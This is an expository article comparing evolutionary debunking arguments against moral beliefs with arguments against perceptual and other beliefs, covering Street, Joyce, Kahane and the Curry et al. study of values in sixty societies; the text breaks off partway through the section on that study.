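# Evolutionary debunking of moral beliefs compared with perceptual beliefs

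## What is a debunking argument, and what does this one threaten?

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that certain beliefs lose their justification because evolution explains them without reference to their truth. Most such arguments concern morality. Natural selection probably favoured ancestors who looked after their children and resented cheats, and most people now believe that parents ought to look after their children and that cheating is wrong. If selection would have given us these beliefs whether or not they were true, learning about their origin seems to weaken our grounds for holding them. The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each developed the argument in detail in 2006, and it is now a standard topic in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and how anyone could know them.

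The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes two uses of the word "morality" that are easily confused. Biologists writing about the evolution of morality mean a set of human traits, such as the capacity to feel guilt or to judge that somebody ought to do something. Someone who wonders whether morality requires great sacrifices for distant strangers is asking which norms to live by. One can fully explain the traits without settling anything about the norms. Debunkers try to connect the two indirectly, by using the explanation of the traits to question whether anyone has good reason for their beliefs about the norms.

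### How the source of a belief can undermine it

Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* gives the example of a man who describes a species of bird he claims to have discovered. You believe him, but later find out that he is a pathological liar and that this is why he told you the story. You no longer have any reason to believe in the species, because his word was your only ground for doing so. You have learnt nothing about birds, though, and the species may still exist, since a liar can say something true by accident.

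Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses an example from Street about American history. One person believes that Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth president because she learnt it at school, and another believes it because a hypnotist put the belief into his head. (Hayes was in fact the nineteenth.) Both may feel equally sure. But competent teachers try to get their pupils to believe truths about history, and stage hypnotists don't, so the pupil can reasonably keep her belief after learning where it came from, while the hypnotist's subject cannot. Street thinks natural selection resembles the hypnotist, because it shaped our moral beliefs without regard to whether they were true.

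Logic students are taught to distrust this sort of reasoning as the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who is supposed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake swallowing its own tail. Nobody could have refuted his later experiments by citing the dream. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives another example, the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that can cause self-loathing. Even if that is true, a critic of Marx still has to find fault with his reasons.

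The origin of a belief can still matter. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, compares a belief to a marble drawn from an urn but not yet seen. Learning that nine in ten marbles in the urn are white gives you evidence about the colour of yours, just as learning how often a belief's source produces true beliefs gives you evidence about that belief. Kekulé's belief is protected because his grounds for it were his experiments, which the dream does not undermine. McBrayer concludes that a belief's history can remove a person's reason for holding it only where that reason is part of the history. In the liar's case, the testimony was both the cause of your belief in the bird and your only evidence for it.

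### Losing a reason and gaining evidence against

McBrayer also gives the clearest example of what a person loses in such cases. You believe that your fuel tank is full because the gauge reads "full". A friend inspects the car and finds that somebody has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, so the needle drifts freely. You should now stop believing that the tank is full, but you have no reason to believe that it is empty. If you learned instead that the factory had fitted the float the wrong way round, so that the gauge read "full" exactly when the tank was empty, you would lose your reason for thinking the tank full and also gain evidence that it is empty.

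Learning that the wire is cut gives you what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes your reason for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Kahane and some others write "undermining" for "undercutting". A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. Learning that the float is reversed gives you both kinds of defeater.

Debunkers of morality normally claim only to undercut moral beliefs, and Kahane stresses that this limits what they can show. Discrediting a person's belief that eating meat is wrong does not show that eating meat is permissible, or even that anyone has reason to think it is. Other people's belief in the opposite may well have an equally discreditable explanation.

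### Kahane's schema

Kahane puts the common form of all these cases into two premises and a conclusion, where S is any person, p any proposition and X whatever brought the belief about:

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

A coin toss is an off-track way to form beliefs, and so is a mother's devotion if she would admire her son just as much for doing the opposite.

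The causal premise requires more than a cause unrelated to the belief's truth, since every belief has some. Had Einstein been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this doesn't count against his belief. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause leave no room in the explanation for anything that does track the truth. He also requires that the person not have since come to hold the belief for good reasons. Marx's illness, for example, might have started him thinking about alienation, but he might then have found sound arguments that sustained his belief.

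This second requirement explains why moral beliefs look more vulnerable than beliefs about benzene. A chemist who loses one ground for a belief can usually look for another. In ethics, as Kahane says, reasons soon run out. People defend some moral beliefs by appealing to more basic ones, but they eventually reach one, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself, that they can support only by saying that it seems true. If an off-track process explains why it seems true, there may be nothing left to justify that belief or the beliefs that depend on it.

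In the evolutionary version of the argument, the causal premise is that our evolutionary history explains why we have the moral beliefs we have, and the epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth. The idea that moral beliefs can be explained without assuming that any of them is true is older than this literature, and Clarke-Doane traces it to Gilbert Harman's 1977 book. Kahane thinks the causal premise is extremely ambitious and that existing evolutionary accounts are far from establishing it. But the debunker does not need any particular account. If our moral dispositions had come from chance changes in gene frequency, with no selection for them, their origin would be even more like a coin toss.

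The argument is also hard to limit to a few moral beliefs. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer used a version of it against particular intuitions. Most people think it worse to push a man under a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him, even when either act would save the same five people. Greene suggests that we recoil from the push because our ancestors evolved a horror of hand-to-hand violence, whereas they had no switches to react to. Greene and Singer expected utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, to survive the argument. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about other people and about ourselves. If the evolutionary explanation discredits our special concern for those nearby, it seems to discredit the concern for others that the utilitarian wants to extend to everyone. Street and Joyce defend this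 general form of the argument, which targets all moral beliefs together.

### Realism and its rivals

The argument threatens moral realism far more than it threatens some other views. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are stance-independent, meaning they are true regardless of the attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon even if everybody believes otherwise, but its value of a thousand dollars depends on us, because it would be worth more if we all came to think so. Realists hold that the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition, so if everyone came to approve of cruelty, everyone would be mistaken.

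Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists hold that moral facts fit within the world as science describes it. A utilitarian who identifies moral obligation with the production of happiness is a naturalist, since happiness is not scientifically mysterious. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are just as objective but that no science could accommodate them. Vavova suspects that debunking arguments pose the greatest problem for non-naturalists, but she thinks they also challenge any realist who accepts that a belief can be adaptive without being true.

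Antirealism here covers any view on which moral truths, if there are any, depend on our attitudes. Some antirealists think there are plenty of moral truths, which depend on us much as the price of the diamond does. Error theorists think there are none. On their view, which J. L. Mackie made famous in 1977, people who make moral judgements are trying to state facts but always fail, because nothing in the world makes such judgements true. Atheists usually take the same view of statements about God. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are attempts to state truths at all. A. J. Ayer thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!" in a tone of disapproval.

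Scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge, is a separate position. An antirealist who thinks that our attitudes make some moral claims true can allow that we know many of them, just as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth. A realist can be a sceptic if she thinks that moral facts exist independently of our attitudes but that we have no way of finding out about them.

The argument threatens realism because realists have to allow that what we value and what is valuable could differ, so it matters a great deal what influenced our beliefs. If our values settle what is valuable, it does not much matter how we came by them. Kahane points out that the epistemic premise makes sense only if realism is assumed, since evolution could not have led us away from a truth independent of our attitudes if there is no such truth. This has an odd result in debates like the one about the trolley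 problem. Bernard Williams opposed utilitarianism but also rejected the objectivity of values, so Greene and Singer's argument gave him no reason to change his mind.

### Two conclusions

Joyce and Street roughly agree that if realism is true, and evolution shaped our moral beliefs as debunkers think it did, then nobody has moral knowledge. They draw different conclusions from this.

Joyce accepts the sceptical result. He believes, on separate grounds, that in ordinary moral talk we claim an authority independent of anyone's attitudes, so he cannot avoid scepticism by reinterpreting that talk. He suggests that we might keep morality as a useful fiction. Street argues that realists must either claim that selection tracked moral truth or admit that the two were unrelated. She finds the sceptical result too implausible to believe and concludes that realism is false. Kahane describes a bleaker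 combination of their views, on which all talk of reasons for action is objective in the way that Joyce thinks moral talk is. Then we could not even be justified in believing that we have reason to adopt the fiction.

Clarke-Doane objects to Street's inference with the case of the liar. When you discover that your informant lies, you give up your beliefs about the new species, but you don't conclude that the facts about birds depend on what people think. The objection shows that "realism is false" does not follow automatically from "our beliefs lack support". But Street also has the premise that we have some moral knowledge, and nobody has any reason to insist on a similar premise about an unknown bird. Her argument therefore depends on how sure we are that we have moral knowledge. It also has every weakness of the sceptical argument, because scepticism counts against realism only if realism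 leads to it.

Neither philosopher needs the conclusion that there are no moral truths, and an undercutting defeater could not deliver it.

### The form of a companions-in-guilt reply

Debunkers also have to avoid casting doubt on too much. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) imagines two people who might make you doubt that a wall is green. An optometrist has run tests which suggest that you confuse blue with green. A sceptic has run no tests, but remarks that all your senses might be deceiving you. The optometrist gives you a reason to doubt your beliefs about colour but not your other beliefs, while the sceptic's doubt extends to everything you believe, and most people dismiss it. Vavova argues that a debunker must, like the optometrist, offer empirical evidence against a limited set of beliefs, because otherwise evolution adds nothing to the argument.

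Evolution, however, shaped our eyes and ears as well as our consciences. Realists have used this fact to build a reply of a kind that philosophers call companions in guilt, after a phrase of Mackie's. It has three lines, where C is some class of beliefs outside morality:

1. If the argument undermines our moral beliefs, it undermines our beliefs of kind C in the same way.
2. It does not undermine our beliefs of kind C.
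3. So it does not undermine our moral beliefs.

Cowie and Rowland give a simple example in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the strategy. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality widely and stubbornly. One reply is that people also disagree stubbornly about the age of the earth, which some put at 6,000 years and scientists at about 4.5 billion, yet nobody infers that the earth has no age. Cowie and Rowland divide such a reply into a companionship claim, that the argument also applies to the other subject, and a costliness claim, that giving up the other subject is unacceptable. Opponents can contest either claim.

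A successful reply of this form shows that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but it doesn't identify the faulty premise or give a positive account of morality. Someone who finds the case against moral beliefs convincing can instead keep line 1 and conclude that our beliefs of kind C are undermined too. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is more confident in those beliefs or in the argument.

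The dispute over evolutionary debunking centers on three candidates for C. The first is perception, which gives us our beliefs about fires and predators. The second is mathematics, including beliefs as simple as 1 + 1 = 2. The third is our standards of evidence, including the assumption that if every tiger so far has eaten meat, we have reason to expect the next one to do the same. Losing these standards would be especially awkward for a debunker, because the debunking argument itself offers facts about our origins as a reason to change our minds.

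## How does natural selection become a problem for moral realism?

Whether the evolutionary argument against moral beliefs also undermines perception, mathematics and our standards of evidence depends on how natural selection creates a problem for the moral realist. Two philosophers developed the argument in 2006 and explained the problem differently. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists face a problem whether they claim that selection tracked moral truth or admit that the two were unrelated.

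Street's argument covers more than morality. She calls a judgement evaluative if it concerns what is good, what someone ought to do or what counts as a reason for doing something, so the argument applies to "you have a reason to keep away from the cliff" as well as "stealing is wrong". Realists about value believe that some evaluative judgements are stance-independently true, but they can accept that such truths sometimes depend partly on attitudes. Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, so the truth that he was depraved depends partly on his attitudes. Realists deny only that this truth depends on anyone's attitude towards it. Street leaves reasons for belief aside, though she thinks the argument extends to them. She presents the whole argument as conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes.

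### Selection's influence on what we value

Street lists six judgements that people accept across many times and cultures, and sets beside them six reversals that hardly anyone accepts. Four of the pairs are:

| Common judgement | Its reversal |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it. | If something would help you survive, that is a reason not to do it. |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers than to our own children. |
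| If someone has treated you well, you have a reason to treat them well. | If someone has treated you well, you have a reason to harm them. |
| If someone has harmed you on purpose, you have a reason to avoid or punish them. | If someone has harmed you on purpose, you have a reason to seek them out and reward them. |

A creature that accepted the first reversal would walk off cliffs and leave few descendants. Selection could favour the judgement about children because relatives share genes, so a gene for helping them can spread even if helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours help when *rB* > *C*, where *r* measures how closely the two animals are related, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper. For a parent and child *r* is one half, so selection favours help that lowers the parent's reproductive success by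 one unit if it raises the child's by more than two. The last two pairs concern reciprocity, and creatures who return favours and avoid those who harm them gain more from cooperation than creatures who do the opposite. If the reversals had been our deepest and most common values, that would have been strong evidence that selection had little influence on our values.

Street thinks our ancestors could inherit what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective, wordless pulls towards treating one thing as calling for another. A bird that feels drawn to feed its chicks may have a primitive version, and a chimpanzee that experiences a threat to its infant as demanding protection has a more sophisticated one. She doesn't suppose that anyone inherits the opinion that one ought to return favours, and people probably differ over such opinions because of culture and upbringing, not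 genes. Selection acted on the tendencies long before anyone could state or question a judgement, and the tendencies then influenced the judgements people came to affirm. People can reject a tendency on reflection, but Street's argument requires only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways.

To support this, she imagines other evolutionary histories. Male lions often kill cubs they did not father, and the mother soon becomes willing to mate with the killer. If we had evolved like lions, men would often have seen killing another man's children as called for, and the mothers would not have held it much against them. If we had evolved like the social insects, we would have felt an overwhelming pull to serve the community and would have seen our own survival as good only when it was useful to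 others.

Darwin had used a similar example in *The Descent of Man*. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely seek a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, pointing out that human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls, among other methods. The writer Frances Cobbe feared that general acceptance of his theory would end human virtue. Darwin was arguing only that any social animal with an intellect near ours would acquire a conscience, though perhaps one very unlike ours, and he did not ask whether the bees' conscience would be mistaken.

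Moral realists can allow that creatures who live differently have some different duties, since killing a brother might do more good in a hive than in a village. But they cannot say that duties differ merely because species approve of different things. If bees and humans disagreed about what matters in the same circumstances, at least one would be wrong, and evolution would explain why both were confident.

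### If selection and moral truth are unrelated

Suppose realists deny any relation between the evolutionary influences on our values and the independent truth. Then selection shaped our values the way wind and tides steer a drifting boat whose sailor wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might occasionally get there, but only by luck, because the wind and tides don't depend on where the sailor wants to go. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them reproduce. If those values also match the independent truth, the match is an extraordinary coincidence and, Street adds, an astonishingly convenient one for the realist.

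Street concludes that most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track. A debunker needs only the weaker conclusion that we have no reason to think our judgements true, which is easier to support because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely they are to be true. We know that a drifting boat will probably miss Bermuda because we know that the island is small and the ocean is large. Street's counterpart to the large ocean is the vast number of logically possible evaluative judgements that selection could have given us. But a realist who thinks that cruelty could not possibly have been good will not treat all these possibilities as equally likely to be true.

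Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, shows how one can discredit a belief without knowing the truth about its subject. Suppose someone tells you that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea, and you find out that he simply assumed the number was the same as the American trade deficit for 2011. You can dismiss his figure without knowing how many fish there are. Distrusting a colour judgement because the person was wearing tinted glasses is different, since we know what tinted glasses do only because we already know what colours things are. Debunkers of morality cannot argue in this second way, because if we could already tell the true moral beliefs from the false ones, we could use that knowledge to correct for the influence of selection.

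Shafer-Landau also states a condition that Street leaves implicit. Even a very unlikely coincidence discredits a belief only if nothing else confirms it. A brainwashed person's opinion may still be reasonable if evidence that the brainwashers did not tamper with also supports it. So scepticism about morality follows only if we have no independent reason to trust our moral beliefs. Street considers two other possible sources of moral knowledge, rational reflection and an ability that arose as a by-product of something else. She replies that reflection only tests some evaluative judgements against others with the same evolutionary history, and that such a specialised ability is unlikely to have arisen by accident.

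### If selection tracked moral truth

Street thinks realists do better to claim a relation between selection's influence on our evaluative judgements and the evaluative truths. We believe that many of our evaluative judgements are true, and selection would have favoured many of the same judgements, so the overlap needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that our ancestors benefited from grasping the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons just as it favoured the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's long neck. On this view, which she calls the tracking account, parents judge that they should look after their children because it is true that they should, and because ancestors who could recognise such truths left more descendants.

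This is a scientific hypothesis about human evolution, so it has to compete with other hypotheses. Street prefers a rival, the adaptive link account, on which certain evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. A reflex links touching a hot surface with withdrawing the hand, and a Venus flytrap's mechanism links an insect's visit with snapping shut. Similarly, the judgement that one should return favours links being helped with helping back. This judgement is a conscious state that a person can examine and revise, unlike a reflex, but it has the same evolutionary function.

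Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, warns against describing this as a contest between selection for truth and selection for survival, because all selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce better. Both accounts agree that making these judgements increased our ancestors' reproductive success, but they disagree about which effect of the judgements was responsible.

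The adaptive link account still requires our ancestors to have known many facts, since nobody can return a favour without knowing who did it. Street holds that our capacity for factual judgement detects a circumstance, and evaluative judgement connects it with a response. On her account, our ancestors needed true beliefs about who had shared food with them, but they did not also need a true belief that sharing food deserves a return. They only had to be disposed to return the favour.

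Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account, and the first is that it is more parsimonious. The tracking account needs independent evaluative truths to explain why certain judgements were useful, while the adaptive link account needs only the behaviour that the judgements led to. Realists can answer that they already believe in evaluative truths on other grounds, so they need not posit them just for this explanation. But the tracking account also requires these truths to have affected who survived, which conflicts with the usual non-naturalist view that moral facts cause nothing.

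The adaptive link account is also clearer about why the judgements were useful. Knowing a truth isn't always an advantage. For most organisms, the ability to detect electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies would waste energy. Street therefore asks how grasping an independent moral truth helped our ancestors. She exempts beliefs about fires and predators from her argument because a fire can burn you and a predator can eat you, but an irreducible moral truth can't harm anyone in such ways. Saying that moral judgements were useful because they were true doesn't explain how their truth helped.

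Her last reason is that the adaptive link account explains more of our judgements. Even if the tracking account were right about the judgements we think true, it would be a remarkable coincidence that selection would have favoured exactly these judgements for their effects alone. The tracking account also does not explain judgements we think false. For example, people tend to believe that someone's belonging to another group is a reason to treat him worse. We would expect this on the adaptive link account, because ancestors who felt this way helped relatives and those most likely to return the help. The tracking account cannot explain the belief by saying that our ancestors perceived its truth if, as many people now think, it is false.

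Realists might reply that selection gave us an imperfect grasp of moral truth, just as it gave us eyes prone to illusions. But to explain why people so often make the particular mistake of group prejudice, they would have to mention the advantages of favouring relatives and likely partners, which is the explanation the adaptive link account already gives. They would then need a reason not to explain the judgements they accept in the same way. Street adds that explaining why some people come to reject group prejudice does not require a tracking account either, since they may reject it because it conflicts with their other values.

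She also asks why nobody judges that infanticide is admirable, that plants are more valuable than human beings, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If these judgements are false, the tracking account can explain their absence only by their falsity. The adaptive link account predicts their absence, because creatures who acted on them would have gained nothing or harmed themselves.

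Street argues that if evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes, a realist can say only that selection led us towards them by tracking them or that it was a distorting influence. Realists have since disputed this with third-factor explanations, in which something connected with both selection and moral truth, such as survival, explains why our moral beliefs match the truth even though selection never tracked it.

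### Naturalism and the badness of pain

Naturalists seem to have an easier way to explain how we could have evolved to track moral facts. If a moral fact is an ordinary natural fact, as water is H₂O, our ancestors could have evolved to notice it as they evolved to notice cliffs. Street grants this but asks how we know which natural facts are the moral facts. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink think we find out by doing moral theory. On their view, we begin with judgements we are sure of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and work out which natural features of people they pick out. But those judgements have the same evolutionary history as our other moral judgements, so Street asks whether we could have evolved to track the identities between moral and natural facts. It is even harder to see how knowing that goodness is a particular natural property could have helped anyone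 to reproduce.

Some naturalists avoid the dilemma because they hold that which natural facts matter depends on our attitudes. On Peter Railton's account, a person's own good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good, but it would no longer be if her attitudes changed enough. Street therefore classifies the account as antirealist.

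Sterelny and Fraser reply more directly by identifying moral facts with facts about cooperation and the conditions that support or undermine it. On this view, true moral beliefs are useful because they help people get along in social life. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication, since selection for tracking the truth is one of several factors that shaped our moral thinking. Their proposal answers Street's question about why true moral beliefs would be useful, but not her question about why moral facts should be identified with these facts in particular. Creatures with the values of lions might identify moral facts with something else, and a realist still has to explain why our identification is the correct one.

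Realists also appeal to pain, whose badness hardly seems to depend on what anyone thinks. Street replies with a second dilemma, which turns on whether a sensation must bother the person who has it to be a pain. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If a pain doesn't have to bother the person who has it, a drug might make a patient enjoy the pain of a broken leg, and it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it. Selection also explains very well why we dislike the sensations that go with broken bones, without assuming that they are bad, so the evolutionary question returns.

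If pain has to bother the person who has it, then its badness depends on an attitude, that person's own unreflective dislike of the sensation. Street takes this to show that realism about pain fails. A realist could reply that attitudes help to make pain bad, much as Hitler's attitudes helped to make him depraved, but that sensations people dislike are bad for them regardless of what anyone thinks about the connection.

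### Making moral truth depend on us

Antirealists can accept the adaptive link account and still say it is no coincidence that our values match the truth about value. Street illustrates this with constructivism, the view that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she does would survive once she had brought all her evaluative judgements into balance with one another, a state called reflective equilibrium. On this view, selection and other causes gave us our starting attitudes, and evaluative truth depends on what would emerge from them. Breaking a bone is bad for us, and it is no accident that we think so. Selection made our ancestors averse to it, without their noticing an independent fact that it was bad, and the aversion holds up when we examine it in the light of everything else we care about.

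People can still be wrong on this view. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after weighing it against the rest of his values, but the standard he fails to meet is his own. Street accepts that, as a consequence, nothing was valuable until living things began to value things.

A realist will find that consequence the hardest to accept. If Darwin's bees reflected thoroughly and still thought they should kill their brothers, the constructivist would have to say that they were right about their own reasons. Street quotes David Lewis, whose theory of value she classes as antirealist, as saying that if we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, we could in one good sense have truly called them valuable. Her argument does not show that this consequence is tolerable, but she holds that it is easier to accept than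 scepticism or a scientifically inferior account of our evolution.

Antirealists might face the same dilemma, since they too rely on evolved judgements when they decide how value depends on attitudes. Street replies that an alien with entirely different values could reach antirealism from the same arguments, so the conclusion does not depend on our particular values. She concedes that this reply assumes the alien would share our standards of evidence, which is a difficulty because she thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief.

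She also thinks the dilemma does not depend on evolution in particular. Any causal explanation of our values would do if it covered enough of them to make scepticism a threat and was better than the hypothesis that we were tracking the truth. Evolution happens to provide such an explanation.

### Joyce's argument about justification

Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) begins by asking why human beings make moral judgements at all. Singer (2006) describes Joyce's answer in a review of the book. Joyce thinks moral judgements purport to have what he calls practical clout, a combination of authority and inescapability. A thief cannot free himself from the prohibition on stealing by not caring about it. Joyce thinks selection favoured this kind of thinking because it motivates people when prudence falters. Someone who feels guilty about letting a friend down is a more reliable partner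 than someone who does not, and a reputation for reliability may serve her long-term interests. Following David Hume, Joyce suggests that people project their emotions onto the world and then experience them as demands from outside. He calls his support for the evolutionary thesis provisional in his *Précis of The Evolution of Morality*.

Joyce had asked in an earlier book, *The Myth of Morality* (2001), why selection would favour beliefs about obligation for this purpose. Harvard University's lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) set out his reasoning. Our ancestors did not know about genes, so spreading them could not have been their reason for helping relatives. A desire to help would work some of the time, but tiredness, distraction or a stronger desire can overcome it. A belief that one is required to help, whatever one wants, is harder to set aside.

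Joyce claims that we inherit a readiness to acquire moral beliefs, but not that any particular moral belief is innate. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, examines the thought experiment that Joyce uses to show why this matters. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then learn that someone once slipped you a pill that causes people to believe exactly that. Joyce thinks you should now treat that belief as dubious. He then changes the pill to fit his evolutionary theory, so that it makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general, and triggers in your surroundings randomly determine which ones. These beliefs seem just as doubtful.

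The altered pill analogy assumes that the sources of our moral beliefs' content were as unrelated to moral truth as the triggers are to the facts about Napoleon. But much of that content came from culture, argument and experience. Sinclair points out that an inherited capacity for moral judgement does not by itself explain any particular judgement, so debunkers must also claim that these other causes did not track moral truth.

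Koon offers a case closer to real evolution. Explorers meet an alien species that refuses to enter certain forests. The aliens' only reason is that the forests are forbidden, which they find obvious. The explorers find large deposits of lead there and infer that the ground once held radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' reproductive cells. Selection gave the aliens an aversion to the forests, which they experience as an obligation to stay out. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they can no longer justifiably believe that the forests are forbidden, at least if they mean this as a realist would.

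The case is persuasive partly because human readers have no interest in defending the rule. They also have no sense of forbiddenness, and probably doubted that there were facts about what is forbidden in this sense before they heard about the thorium. A moral realist can say that much of the case's persuasiveness comes from this prior doubt. To judge how persuasive the evolutionary discovery is on its own, we would have to imagine belonging to the species and finding the rule as obvious as we now find the wrongness of torture.

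Joyce's argument in his 2006 book rests on three claims, quoted by Sinclair, about the best explanation of our moral judgements. The explanation does not imply that the judgements are true, does not assume their truth in the background, and does not include their truth under another description, as an explanation that mentions only H₂O includes water. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs come from a process "entirely independent of their truth", and that we have no grounds one way or the other for maintaining them.

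The third claim rules out the naturalist's reply. Sterelny and Fraser would object that facts about cooperation appear throughout the evolutionary explanation, and that these are moral facts. Joyce replies that no fact about the world has the inescapable authority that moral judgements presuppose. So the dispute depends on whether moral facts must have that authority, which the evolutionary evidence does not settle.

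Joyce's view of what the argument can show has changed over time. In his 2001 book he argued that our moral beliefs are probably false. In his example, paranoia makes John believe that Sally is out to get him whatever she does. If we also know that Sally is unlikely to be out to get him, we can infer that John's belief is probably false. But the moral version of this argument needs the premise that there are unlikely to be any moral demands on us. According to Harvard University's notes, Joyce supports this premise with Harman's argument that we do not need moral facts to explain anything, but if that argument succeeds, the evolutionary story adds nothing. In his 2006 book Joyce claims only that moral beliefs lack justification. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) says the most promising debunking argument is a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof. His more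 recent book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, uses the unreliability of moral intuitions as one of three arguments that there are no moral facts. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) is not convinced by Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions.

### Where the two arguments differ

Joyce accepts the moral scepticism that Street uses as a reason to give up realism. Sinclair reports that Joyce uses "justification debunking" for arguments that people are not justified in holding their moral beliefs, and "theory debunking" for arguments against a philosophical view such as realism.

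The two arguments therefore rely on realism to different degrees. Street's sceptical conclusion follows only if realism is true. Joyce's argument starts from ordinary moral judgements, which he understands as purporting to have an authority that does not depend on what anyone wants. To answer this argument, a constructivist would first have to persuade him that a truth dependent on our attitudes could be a moral truth at all. Joyce (2013) argues that debunking can work even if noncognitivism is true, and Sinclair agrees that the argument needs only the assumption that moral judgements are the sort of thing people can be justified in making.

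Joyce's argument targets only moral judgements, whereas Street's covers all judgements about what there is reason to do. Joyce could allow that a person is justified in believing she has reason to avoid pain while denying that she is justified in believing it wrong to cause pain to others. Street's argument threatens both beliefs if one is a realist about them. Basing morality on reasons of self-interest is therefore harder to defend as a reply to Street than as a reply to Joyce.

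Street and Joyce also connect the evolutionary explanation with justification in different ways. Street asks how likely it is that our values would match an independent truth. Joyce relies on the fact that we can explain our moral beliefs without mentioning their truth. Koon remarks that most philosophers reject the causal principle behind Joyce's version and that Street never clearly states hers. An example of Sinclair's shows the trouble with the simplest form of Joyce's principle. I am justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining my belief.

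Finally, Street's and Joyce's arguments depend on different claims about evolution. *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation published in The Humanist, calls Street's approach content debunking and Joyce's capacity debunking, and recommends the capacity approach to debunkers. Street's version has the advantage of not requiring an innate faculty for moral thought, only that selection pushed us towards some values and away from others. Joyce's premise would be true and Street's false if selection gave us only a general readiness to moralise and culture supplied all the content. The reverse would hold if selection made us love our children and resent cheats, but moral concepts were a later cultural invention.

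## How much of human morality did natural selection shape?

Street's debunking argument about the content of our values and Joyce's about our capacity for moral judgement both rest on claims about the human past. Street trusts the outline of her evolutionary story but is sceptical of its details. She also warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation, since some traits spread by chance or arise as side effects of others. If selection gave us moral tendencies, we would expect to find similar values in very different societies, early signs of them in infants, and simpler versions in related species, and researchers have looked for all three.

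### Values in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the idea that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. They used game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose, to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They predicted that no society would regard any of them as bad.

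They used an archive of ethnographies, the books and reports in which anthropologists describe particular societies, and chose sixty societies to represent every region of the world. Searches for passages about ethics and norms found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 described the behaviour as morally good.

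| Behaviour | Societies where it was recorded as good | Share of the sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one, but seven other paragraphs showed them approving of respect for property. For fairness, the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a conflict and left out general praise of sharing, so the low figure does not mean that most societies disapprove of fairness. The coders also found more values in the societies that ethnographers had described at greater length, so some of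 the gaps probably reflect what the ethnographers chose to write about.

The near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because the coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Words like "loyalty" and "bravery" already praise the behaviour they describe, so an ethnographer who uses them will almost always be recorded as reporting approval. Still, the coders also looked for condemnation, and across sixty societies they had many chances to find it.

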